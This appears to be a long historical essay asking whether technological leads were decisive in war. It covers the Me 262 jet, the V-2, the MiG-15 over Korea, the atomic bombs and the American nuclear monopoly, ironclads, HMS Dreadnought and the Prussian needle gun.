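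Getting trained units into action took even longer than building the aircraft. The Luftwaffe decided on mass production in the summer of 1943. By January 1945 it had received more than 500 Me 262s, but according to its own records, only about 60 were in operational units on 10 January, none of them day fighters. The first fully trained day-fighter group was ready in late February, about 18 months after the production order and 11 weeks before Germany surrendered. Even then, some pilots had flown only about a hundred hours in total. On 9 April, the last date with detailed figures, operational units had about 180 Me 262s, including 143 day fighters. Estimates of total production range from about 1,200 to more than 1,400, but only about 300 saw combat.

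### The battle of 18 March 1945

On 18 March 1945 the US Eighth Air Force sent 1,329 bombers and 733 fighters to northern Germany, most of them to Berlin. Thirty-seven Me 262 jets took off to meet them, with a similar number of piston-engined fighters, and 28 of the jets got into action. The National WWII Museum's *Bombing Berlin* describes how the jets used cloud to get past the escorts, lined up side by side and fired salvos of rockets at close range. They shot down seven bombers in eight minutes.

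After checking American records, Price credited the jets with eight bombers for two jets lost, though their pilots had claimed 12 bombers and a fighter. Anti-aircraft guns did more damage, hitting 714 bombers and forcing 16 to crash-land behind Soviet lines. Altogether the Americans lost 24 bombers and six fighters, with 178 men killed, wounded or captured. The Germans lost three pilots. More than 3,000 tons of bombs still fell on Berlin, killing perhaps 3,000 civilians.

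The jets shot down four bombers for each jet lost, which was a good ratio, but the eight bombers they destroyed were only 0.6 percent of the force. Under Lanchester's square law, each of the 28 jets would have needed to be about 685 times as effective as an escort to match all 733 escorts, so the pilots were wise to go around them. At that day's success rate, Germany would have needed about 465 jets in action to shoot down a tenth of the bombers, more than three times as many jets as its day-fighter units had in April.

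Price's figures for other days show the same problem of scale, and how badly a day could go.

| Date | Jets sent up | Allied aircraft lost to jets | Jets lost in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1944 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 18 March 1945 | 37 | 8 | 2 |
| 31 March 1945 | 58 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 April 1945 | 55 | About 17 | 27 |

### How the Allies fought back

The Allies could fight the Me 262 with piston-engined fighters, which could often out-turn it and could catch it in a dive or when it was taking off or landing. On 7 October 1944 Urban Drew, an American pilot circling at 15,000 feet, watched two Me 262s start their take-off. He waited until they had left the ground, then dived and shot down both before they could reach fighting speed. The Allies kept standing patrols over the jet airfields, which were easy to find because jets needed long, smooth runways. The Luftwaffe had to protect take-offs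 and landings with piston-engined fighters and anti-aircraft guns. On 10 April 1945, American fighters caught many of the jets coming home short of fuel.

Bombing also kept jets out of the air. One raid in September 1944 destroyed 60 on the ground, according to Bradsher. The jets did not need high-octane petrol, but attacks on oil plants left the Luftwaffe so short of fuel that the first jet wing barely had enough to train its pilots. In January 1945 the American bomber commander Carl Spaatz gave jet factories the same priority as oil. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, reports that American planners feared Germany might regain control of its skies if the war lasted past June. But the Eighth Air Force found no opportunity to bomb the jet factories in January, and by the end of that month the planners had stopped worrying that jets would decide the air war.

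### Hitler's order and other missed chances

In May 1944 Hitler was furious to learn that none of the Me 262s could carry bombs, and he ordered the Luftwaffe to make the aircraft a bomber. Galland and others later blamed this order for wasting Germany's best fighter. Bradsher agrees, and estimates that it delayed the fighter by six months. Production figures appear to support this view, since factories delivered 239 Me 262s as bombers and only 76 as fighters from June to October 1944.

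Price estimates that Hitler's order delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks. Production engines became available in reasonable numbers only in August and September, and by then more than 100 fighter airframes were standing idle without them. Hitler had dropped the order by September according to Price, or by early November according to Bradsher. The first fighter unit had plenty of aircraft by the standards of the time, but by the end of October it had gone from 30 serviceable jets to three, mostly because of technical faults and pilot error. More fighter airframes would not have fixed either problem, so Price's estimate is more convincing, though the order may also have slowed the training of later units.

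The order also came too late to be the reason Germany lost the air war. In April 1944, Galland had told a conference that the Americans already had air superiority and that the Luftwaffe had lost more than 1,000 flying personnel in four months of daylight fighting.

Price even defends Hitler's reasoning. He thinks that 50 jets bombing and strafing the beaches on D-Day might have made the landing at Omaha Beach fail, whereas 50 jet fighters would have made little difference against the thousands of Allied aircraft overhead. But the jets were not ready by June. When they did attack troops in strength, on 14 February 1945, they flew 55 sorties and dropped about 27 tonnes of bombs but did little damage. Men crowded on a beach would have been an easier target, but the attack Price imagines would still have needed a good deal of luck to succeed.

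A much earlier start might have mattered more. Boyne, an American aviation historian, suggests that the Me 262 could have appeared in the spring of 1943, and perhaps changed the air war, if the necessary engine research had been done. No fighters could then escort American bombers deep into Germany. In October 1943, German piston-engined fighters and guns brought down 60 of the 291 bombers sent to Schweinfurt, and the Americans stopped such raids until they had long-range escorts. A few hundred jets could have made the daylight campaign much harder to resume.

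But when the Jumo 004 first flew in an Me 262, in July 1942, the experimental engines lasted four or five hours, according to Bradsher. In 1944–45, it took about eight months to get from a settled engine design to a trained fighter group. At that pace, Junkers would have had to settle the design by the autumn of 1942, with better alloys than it had. Boyne's scenario therefore requires an earlier breakthrough in engines, which orders to the aircraft factories could not have produced.

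### The Meteor and the V-2

Britain's jet, the Gloster Meteor, had a much better engine but made even less difference. Its Rolls-Royce Welland ran for 150 hours between overhauls, six times as long as the Jumo 004. The first Meteors were slower than the Me 262 and hardly faster than the best British piston-engined fighters. The University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* records that Meteors went into action in July 1944 against the V-1, a small pilotless jet packed with explosives. They destroyed about 14 of the nearly 2,000 V-1s that British fighters brought down. A few Meteors moved to the Continent in 1945 but never fought an Me 262.

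Britain was in less of a hurry than Germany because its piston-engined fighters were already winning. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland built 745 jet engines during the war, while Germany built almost 6,500. According to the publisher's summary of Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, Britain emphasised design over production and finished the war with an unrivalled range of designs. The British Meteor had reliable engines but was not decisive, so reliability alone would not have made the Me 262 decisive either.

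Germany's V-2 rocket had an even clearer technical lead. It carried about a tonne of explosive and arrived faster than sound, and the Allies could not shoot it down in flight. Germany began firing it at Paris and London in September 1944. The National WWII Museum counts more than 3,000 hits on Allied-held territory by March 1945 and more than 4,500 deaths, or about one and a half deaths per hit. In those seven months, the rockets delivered roughly as much explosive as American bombers dropped on Berlin on 18 March 1945 alone. The V-2 was too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city.

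The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the rocket programme cost about 2 billion marks, or half a billion wartime dollars. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the resources Germany spent on V-weapons could have produced 24,000 fighters, though Germany would not have had the fuel or pilots to fly them. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp assembled the V-2 underground. About 20,000 people died in the camp system, several times as many as the rockets killed. The Allies never found a way to stop a V-2 in flight, so Germany kept its lead until the end of the war, but the weapon did too little damage for the lead to matter.

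### From the Nene to the MiG-15

After the war, the Soviet Union first copied captured Jumo engines. In 1946–47, Britain's Labour government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviets a few dozen jet engines, including the Nene, which had about 5,000 pounds of thrust, two and a half times that of the Jumo 004. Soviet engineers copied the Nene without a licence and used it in the MiG-15, a swept-wing fighter that first flew in December 1947.

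MiG-15s appeared over Korea on 1 November 1950 and outclassed the American jets there. The United States already had a comparable fighter, the F-86 Sabre, in service elsewhere, and it flew its first combat missions in Korea in mid-December. The MiG's lead in Korea therefore lasted about six weeks.

But on 23 October 1951, MiG-15s got past the escorts of eight B-29 heavy bombers attacking an airfield at Namsi, in North Korea, shot down three and badly damaged most of the others. Within days, the US Air Force stopped sending B-29s into that area by day, which the Me 262 had not forced it to do with its bombers. The B-29s were slow, and the MiGs had reliable engines and far outnumbered them. The MiGs also flew from bases in China that American pilots had orders not to attack, so the Americans could not freely repeat the airfield patrols of 1944–45. The B-29s went on bombing at night, however,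 and the war ended in a stalemate in 1953.

The fighting between Sabres and MiGs is a test of how much pilots matter when their aircraft are roughly equal. The MiG climbed faster, flew higher and had heavier guns, while the Sabre handled better at high speed and had a better gunsight. The US Air Force originally claimed to have shot down 792 MiGs and lost 78 Sabres in air combat, a ratio of about ten to one. Soviet units claimed to have shot down more than 1,000 enemy aircraft of all types and lost 335 of their own. Pilots on both sides overclaimed, and the Americans also attributed some Sabre combat losses to other causes. In 2008, John Stillion and Scott Perdue of RAND estimated the ratio at about 1.8 to one overall, and only 1.3 to one against Soviet pilots.

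If those estimates are right, the Sabre's advantage came largely from facing Chinese and North Korean pilots, many of whom had little training. The Soviets flew the same MiGs, but their first units included many Second World War veterans. Pilot skill can't explain the whole difference, because the Soviets also had orders to stay away from the front line and usually chose when to fight. Still, the original ten-to-one figure is poor evidence that the Sabre was a much better aircraft.

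## What did the first atomic bombs and the American monopoly achieve?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, so the American lead lasted about 49 months. Japan surrendered within a month of the first test. Over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin, but it backed down over Iran and Turkey and did not go to war with the West.

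### Did the bombs make Japan surrender?

The bomb that fell on Hiroshima on 6 August fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another. Less than 2 percent of the uranium split before the explosion blew it apart. The bomb that fell on Nagasaki three days later used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The two bombs killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people. The United States could have dropped a third bomb later in August and a fourth in early September.

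Japan had already lost the war when the United States dropped the atomic bombs. An American blockade was cutting off its food and fuel, and American bombers had firebombed 66 of its cities. The atomic bombs therefore can't have determined who won. Historians disagree about whether they shortened the war, and whether the Americans would otherwise have had to invade.

Japan's leaders still hoped to avoid unconditional surrender in one of two ways. The army's plan, Ketsu-Go, was to inflict such heavy losses on the first American landing that the United States would offer better terms. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, wanted the Soviet Union, still neutral, to mediate. When the Allies demanded surrender in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, Japan put off its answer while it waited to hear from Moscow.

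Soviet armies invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early on 9 August. The six members of Japan's Supreme War Council met that morning, learned during the meeting that Nagasaki had been bombed, and could not agree. Some would surrender on the single condition that the emperor kept his throne, while others also wanted Japan to disarm itself, try its own war criminals and escape occupation. Emperor Hirohito chose the single condition that night. The Americans replied that their commander would have authority over him, and he accepted their terms on 14 August.

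The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give the bombs most of the credit. Ketsu-Go depended on an American invasion, and a country with atomic bombs might not need to invade. Asada relies heavily on a meeting on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, at which the emperor told Togo that the new weapon made it "less and less possible to continue the war". In *Ending the Pacific War* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2009), Frank argues that only the emperor could break the deadlock, and that no record shows him mentioning the Soviet attack when he did so. His radio broadcast of 15 August mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet attack.

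Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, makes the fullest case that the Soviet attack led Japan to surrender. On 7 August, after the cabinet had discussed Hiroshima, Foreign Minister Togo cabled his ambassador in Moscow to press again for an answer about Soviet mediation. The Supreme War Council did not meet until three days after Hiroshima, within hours of the Soviet invasion. On 13 August the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, warned that if Japan delayed, the Soviets would take its northern island, Hokkaido. "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States," he said. Japan's rulers thought the Americans more likely than the Soviets to let the emperor keep his throne.

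In *The Winning Weapon?*, Wilson (2007) similarly argues that both of Japan's plans could still have worked after Hiroshima, but that neither could after the Soviet invasion. The invasion clearly ruled out mediation, but its effect on Ketsu-Go is less clear. On the night of 9 August, the army's chief of staff told the emperor that the Soviet attack was unfavourable but did not invalidate the plan.

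Asada's argument about the meeting of 8 August now looks weaker. His main source put the meeting in the morning, but the emperor's official annals, published in 2014, put it at 4:40 in the afternoon. Chijiwa points out in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States* (2025) that a telegram had arrived at noon saying that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, would see Japan's ambassador that night. The emperor may therefore have been telling Togo to hurry the talks with Moscow rather than to accept the Potsdam terms.

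The surviving records can't settle the argument. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, an exchange of letters, Asada points out that the Japanese government systematically destroyed its files before the Americans arrived. Historians therefore depend on what people said after the war, when many had interests to protect. Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, said that the bombs alone could have ended the war, but he had supported the failed attempt at Soviet mediation. The navy's chief of staff thought the Soviet attack had done more. The army's deputy chief of staff said he could not tell. Hasegawa argues that Japanese leaders said little about the Soviet Union after 9 August because they were embarrassed at having trusted it. He may be right, but this reasoning lets him count both their statements and their silence as evidence for his theory.

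The two sides are also partly explaining different decisions. Hasegawa explains why the council finally had to consider the Potsdam terms, and Frank explains why the emperor accepted them. The armed forces then had to decide whether to obey, and the commands in China and South-East Asia at first said they would not. On 17 August the emperor told his troops to stop fighting. He gave the Soviet Union's entry into the war as the reason and did not mention the bomb. Hasegawa takes this as a sign that Soviet entry was what really mattered. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay argues instead that the emperor chose the reason most likely to persuade commanders overseas, who had reason to fear Soviet armies but not atomic bombs.

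Hasegawa thinks that the Soviet attack alone would almost certainly have brought surrender before 1 November, when the Americans planned to invade, and that the two bombs alone probably would not have. Asada thinks that Japan might have held out past that date without the bombs. American leaders had expected a lot from the Soviet attack. The Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes General George Marshall's advice to President Harry Truman that the attack might be "the decisive action levering them into capitulation".

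The bombs probably helped to end the war in August, if only by giving an excuse to leaders who already wanted peace. The navy minister called the bombs and the Soviet attack gifts from heaven, because they let Japan surrender without admitting that its rulers feared a revolt at home. But nobody has shown that the bombs were necessary, since the Soviet Union attacked before anyone could see what the bombs would achieve alone. The dispute is over weeks or months of war, which still mattered because, at the war's average rate, 100,000 to 150,000 people were dying in China every month.

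### A small arsenal

Japan had no atomic bombs and almost no way to stop a bomber. The Soviet Union was much larger and better defended, and for most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs to use against it. The standard count and the yields below appear in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen published the higher count in 2006.

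| Year | Warheads, standard count | Warheads, higher count | Total yield, standard count (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

Production rose so fast after 1947 that counting in December instead of June could explain much of the difference.

Until mid-1948 the United States had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, all B-29s in one group in New Mexico. To reach the Soviet Union, they would first have had to fly to bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the assembly teams together could prepare two a day. At that rate, preparing the 50 bombs the country had in 1948 would have taken 25 days.

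Finding and hitting the targets was also difficult. Much of what the Air Force knew about Soviet cities came from old maps and photographs. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic attack, in late 1948 and then ordered a practice raid on an American city. No crew hit its target, and across 303 bombing runs, half the simulated bombs landed more than 10,100 feet (about 3 kilometres) away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to do the intended damage.

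The Soviet Union had the stronger ground forces. It had about 175 divisions, including 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe outside its own borders, while Britain estimated in March 1949 that the West could muster about ten. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in two to six months. Avey thinks any exaggeration on their part was too small to change the result.

American war plans therefore began with Allied troops withdrawing to Britain and the Suez area while bombers attacked Soviet cities and industry. The United States would then raise an army to retake Europe, much as it had in the Second World War. The air part of Halfmoon, a plan from May 1948, called for dropping 50 bombs on 20 cities, which would have used up the entire stockpile by the standard count. Trojan, approved that December, required 133 bombs for 70 cities.

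In May 1949 a committee of officers from all three services, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff the first systematic estimate of what such an attack would do. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that the bombers would carry out the plan successfully, which LeMay's exercise had made doubtful. Even so, it estimated that Soviet industrial capacity would fall by only 30 to 40 percent. The bombs would kill as many as 2.7 million people, but they would not by themselves make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control, and most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight. The Soviet army would still be able to advance into Western Europe, though it would weaken later as supplies ran short.

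Harmon and colleagues still recommended using the bombs early in any war, because the United States had no other way to do serious damage quickly. They estimated that the atomic monopoly would have helped the United States in a long war but would not have won a short one.

### What the monopoly did in peacetime

A state can use a weapon to deter an opponent from starting something or to compel it to change what it is already doing. The American monopoly did very little to compel the Soviet Union. At a conference in London in September 1945, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, jokingly told the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, that if he kept stalling, Byrnes would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov joked back and conceded nothing. Over the next three years, communist governments took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

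This is weaker evidence that atomic threats don't work than it seems, because the United States hardly made any. Soviet troops occupied most of these countries, and American leaders did not consider Eastern Europe worth another war. But a government gains little from a threat it is unwilling to carry out, whatever weapons it has.

Iran looks more like a success. Soviet troops who had been there since 1941 stayed past their agreed departure date of 2 March 1946, then left by May. Truman later said he had forced them out with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also taken its complaint to the United Nations and promised the Soviets an oil agreement. When Iran later broke that promise, the Soviet army did not return, which is better evidence of Soviet caution than the original withdrawal. In August 1946 the Soviet Union demanded shared control of the Turkish Straits,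 then dropped the matter after Turkey refused with American and British support.

The most serious test came in Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany but had American, British and French sectors. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes into these sectors, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. The American monopoly did not deter this blockade. The United States then sent 60 B-29s to Britain, but this was a weak threat. Avey finds that the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs and that Soviet leaders probably knew it, though the online encyclopedia American Foreign Relations suggests that the aircraft may have been able to carry them.

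American and British aircraft supplied West Berlin for almost a year, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 without stopping West Germany's creation. It could have made the airlift much harder by jamming radar, but its officers kept helping manage the air routes. It also let a lot of food and coal reach the western sectors from its own zone. Avey argues that fear of an atomic war helped keep the blockade mild, but acknowledges that no document shows Soviet leaders discussing the bomb when making decisions about Berlin. Even without the bomb, they had reasons to avoid another war so soon after losing more than 20 million people.

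Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs could frighten only "those with weak nerves", but in private he took them very seriously. After the Soviet test, he remarked that the Americans might have tried their bomb on the Soviet Union if the test had come a year or a year and a half later. The historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look frightened. This explains why the Soviet government refused to compromise over Germany but avoided shooting at the transport aircraft supplying West Berlin.

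Some people thought the monopoly had saved Western Europe. Winston Churchill said in March 1949 that without the American bomb, it would have become communist and London would have been bombarded. But few senior American officials believed that the Soviet Union intended to start a war, so there may have been no planned attack to deter.

The argument that the bomb reassured America's own side is stronger. The US Army shrank from over eight million men at the end of the war to under two million nine months later. The United States still helped create a West German state that Moscow bitterly opposed, and in April 1949 it promised through NATO to defend Western Europe. Those policies would have looked much more dangerous with ten army divisions and no atomic bombs. NATO and West Germany also outlasted the monopoly, although American money and European fear of the Soviet Union would have been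 strong reasons to create them even without the bomb.

American atomic superiority deterred neither North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950, which Stalin had approved, nor China's entry into the war that autumn. When the war began, the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. Truman told reporters in November that his government had always considered using the bomb, which alarmed the British so much that their prime minister flew to Washington. According to American Foreign Relations, Truman held back partly because he thought the real Soviet attack would come in Europe, where he would need the whole stockpile. He also worried about Soviet retaliation and allied opinion. If the bomb failed to produce a clear result in Korea, it would frighten the Soviet Union less afterwards.

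### Why the United States did not attack first

The United States first tried to manage the end of its monopoly by treaty. In June 1946 its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control atomic energy and punish violators. No country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that everyone destroy their bombs within three months, with no inspections. Neither side would accept the other's plan.

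Others wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's atomic plants before they could threaten it. In 1948 Churchill privately urged the Americans to threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

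Truman's government rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds. NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also said that bombing would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from taking most of Europe and Asia. To keep the monopoly for good, the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union or bomb it again whenever it rebuilt its atomic plants. The Americans had no agents inside the country to tell them where those plants were.

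Timing was a further obstacle. In the first section's notation, the lead (L) was 49 months. But by the standard count, the United States had fewer than the 133 bombs that Trojan required in 1948, and passed that number only by 1949. Fielding (F) therefore took at least three years, and perhaps nearly four, which left about a year at most for a war that planners expected to be long (E). In 1946, when the Soviet Union was weakest, the United States had nine bombs. It kept some advantage after the Soviet test, because the Soviets needed years to build a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. But from then on, each month of delay also increased the risk of retaliation.

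### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union caught up almost exactly four years after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Americans had taken about three and a half years to build the first bomb, and according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, no country has done it faster.

Spies gave Soviet scientists about 1,000 pages of relevant information. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, both told them that plutonium is easier to obtain than bomb-grade uranium but explodes too early in a gun-type bomb, so it has to be squeezed from all sides, as in the Nagasaki bomb. Gordin singled out this fact in a talk at the Carnegie Council. The first Soviet bomb worked this way, though by Gordin's account Fuchs and Hall supplied the idea and not the calculations. Much of the rest of the information came from the Smyth Report, an official history that the American government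 published in August 1945. Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they began.

The Soviet Union's worst shortage was uranium. Groves had secretly bought 97 percent of the world's known supply, much of it from the Belgian Congo. But few people had searched for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly common. Stalin sent prospectors across Central Asia, took factories from occupied countries and gave the bomb project whatever it needed, while much of the population remained desperately poor.

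American forecasts of the Soviet bomb varied enormously.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | Autumn 1945 | Spring 1948 | About 1½ years too early |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Autumn 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11–16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
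| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | About 4 years too late, or 1 |

Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone else on this list, but his forecast was the least accurate. He was right that uranium and heavy industry would be the hardest parts for the Soviet Union, but he judged its economy by what it could do in normal conditions. He also couldn't explain one of his main reasons, his control of the world's uranium, because it was secret. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. Their forecasts were more accurate partly because they underestimated the industrial problem, which Stalin then solved by force.

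By 1948 many forecasters had settled on an estimate of about five years for the first Soviet bomb. Gordin points out that this agreement meant little, because some people who had said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947, and they often meant different things by "having a bomb." He thinks the Soviet bomb should have been easier to predict than artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. The forecasters of the 1940s had only one rival to watch and already knew how to build a bomb.

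### Does nuclear superiority win disputes?

Political scientists have tried to answer this question by counting cases, and in 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies that seemed to disagree. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for threats by other states. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, by Matthew Kroenig, examined 26 pairs of opponents in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals in about 54 percent of the pairs, compared with about 15 percent for the side with fewer.

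Both results could be true, because the studies address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether nuclear weapons help a state change an opponent's behaviour through threats. Kroenig asks whether having more of them than the opponent helps in a crisis between nuclear-armed states, and counts a state as successful even if it only defended what it already had. Nuclear weapons could be good for defending what a state has and poor for taking more, which would fit what happened in Berlin quite well.

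Kroenig's main objection to the other study is that it leaves out opponents who gave in before anyone threatened them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear state has 100 disputes. Its opponents give in at once in 50 of them, and it makes threats in the other 50, of which 10 succeed. Its threats have a 20 percent success rate, but it gets its way 60 times. Suppose a non-nuclear state also has 100 disputes, but its opponents give in at once in only 10, and 29 of its 90 threats succeed. Its threats have a higher success rate, 32 percent, but it gets its way only 39 times. Nobody knows how often real opponents gave in without being threatened, so the example shows only that the low success rate might be misleading.

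Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that Kroenig's sample is too small to support his conclusion. Each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side, so the 52 observations cover only 26 contests, and several of those belong to the same crisis. Reclassifying a few of them can change the result. The historian Francis Gavin has objected to the whole approach, arguing that one well-documented crisis can reveal more than a table in which very different crises count equally.

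Kroenig's study also can't include the American monopoly, because it covers only cases where both sides had nuclear weapons. The other study covers those years, but the United States made so few explicit atomic threats then that they can have little effect on the total.

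## Do ironclads, breech-loading rifles, poison gas and tanks show the same pattern?

In the main cases, a lead mattered when one side had enough of the new technology, had people trained to use it, and could achieve its aim before the enemy found a counter, as Fighter Command did in 1940. The German jets made little difference because too few arrived in time, and the V-2 because it did too little damage.

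| Weapon | Entry into service or first use | Numbers at that point | Copy or countermeasure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironclad CSS *Virginia* | March 1862 | 1 | USS *Monitor* | Under a day |
| HMS *Dreadnought* | December 1906 | 1 | German *Nassau*, October 1909 | 34 months |
| Prussian needle gun | Adopted 1840, used against Austria 1866 | Whole Prussian infantry by 1866 | Austrian breech-loaders, 1867 | About 26 years from adoption, under a year from the war |
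| Chlorine | April 1915 | 5,730 cylinders | Simple masks; British chlorine, September 1915 | Days to weeks; 5 months |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | Over a million shells in ten days | British mustard gas, September 1918 | 14 months |
| Tank | September 1916 | 18 in action | Armour-piercing bullets; German tanks, March 1918 | Same day; 18 months |

### One day at Hampton Roads

Early in the American Civil War, the Union navy blockaded the Confederate coast, mostly with wooden ships. The Confederates took the hull of a burnt Union frigate, the *Merrimack*, built a sloping iron shelter 4 inches thick over its guns, and renamed it *Virginia*. It was slow and hard to turn, and it needed water more than 20 feet deep. Most of its crew had practised with the guns for only a few days. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Hampton Roads* describes the *Virginia*'s attack on 8 March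 1862 as a trial trip.

That afternoon, *Virginia* rammed and sank one large wooden warship and set another on fire, while Union shot bounced off its armor. A third ship, the *Minnesota*, had run aground, but the water was too shallow for *Virginia* to come within a mile of it. The Confederates withdrew for the night, planning to destroy the *Minnesota* in the morning.

At about nine that evening the Union ironclad *Monitor* arrived from New York, with two heavy guns in a revolving turret. The next morning the two ships fired at each other for more than three hours, often at very close range, and neither could sink the other. The Union had ordered *Monitor* the previous October, knowing that the Confederates were converting the *Merrimack* into *Virginia*, so its response began five months before *Virginia* fired a shot. France had already launched an armoured warship in 1859 and Britain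 in 1860, and Union ironclad gunboats were already in service, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Clash of the Ironclads*.

If *Monitor* had arrived a day later, *Virginia* would probably have destroyed the *Minnesota* as well. But it's hard to see how *Virginia* could have won the war, since it was too deep for many harbours and not seaworthy enough for the open ocean. The American Battlefield Trust says that the battle restored the blockade and freed a Union army to advance towards Richmond, the Confederate capital. Fear of *Virginia* still kept Union ships out of the James River, the direct water route to the city, for two months. The Confederates then lost their base at Norfolk and blew the ship up on 11 May.

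### HMS Dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about 3 knots faster. It also made Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world, look out of date. Critics complained that the navy had thrown away its lead in older battleships and invited Germany to compete on equal terms. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the ship through, replied that someone else would soon have built one. He had a good case, because the US Congress had authorised two battleships whose main guns were all large in March 1905, seven months before work on *Dreadnought* began.

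Germany took 34 months to put its first equivalent of *Dreadnought* into service. Britain gained little directly from this lead because the two countries were at peace, and the Royal Navy had only one such ship for the first 26 months. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that its new battleships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, and did not finish until June 1914.

Britain stayed ahead after Germany had copied the design because it had more shipyards and spent more on its navy. At Jutland, the largest naval battle of the First World War, Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 16. Under the square law, each German battleship would have needed to be about three times as effective as a British one. The German fleet sank more ships than it lost, then went home, and Britain kept control of the North Sea. By then the British advantage was a lead in numbers,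 which had very little to do with who built the first one. (*Dreadnought* itself missed Jutland. Its one notable success in the war was ramming a submarine.)

### The needle gun and the Chassepot

In the 1860s most infantry still loaded their rifles from the muzzle. A Prussian soldier with a needle gun opened the breech at the back of the barrel, pushed in a paper cartridge and closed the bolt. When he pulled the trigger, a long needle pierced the cartridge and set off the charge. He could fire about six times a minute and reload lying down. An Austrian with a muzzle-loader fired perhaps twice a minute and usually stood up to reload. But the needle gun leaked hot gas from the breech, its needles broke, and it was less accurate than the Austrian rifle at long range.

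Prussia adopted the needle gun in December 1840 under a name meant to disguise how it worked, and took about 25 years to give it to all its infantry. Prussia kept its lead despite this delay because its rivals were slow to copy the gun. Austrian troops fought alongside the Prussians against Denmark in 1864 and saw how effective it was. But Austria was short of money, its generals feared that soldiers with fast-firing rifles would waste ammunition, and it had recently trained its infantry to charge with the bayonet.

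In the war of 1866 those charges were disastrous. At Hühnerwasser, on 26 June, the Prussians lost 50 men and the Austrians 277. At Náchod the next day, the Prussians lost 1,122 and the Austrians 5,719. The Austrians lost about five men for each Prussian in both fights, more than the threefold difference in rate of fire would suggest. Attacking upright in close formation probably accounts for much of the rest, and the Austrian figures also include prisoners. The rifle did not guarantee victory. At Trautenau, on the same day as Náchod, the Austrians drove the Prussians back, though they lost more than three times as many men.

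The main battle, at Königgrätz on 3 July, involved more than 200,000 men on each side. Austria's better artillery held up the Prussians for hours, until a second Prussian army arrived on the Austrian flank. Prussia lost about 9,000 men, and Austria and its Saxon allies lost between 32,000 and 45,000, many of them captured. The flank attack decided the battle, but the needle gun probably helped the first Prussian army hold on until the second arrived.

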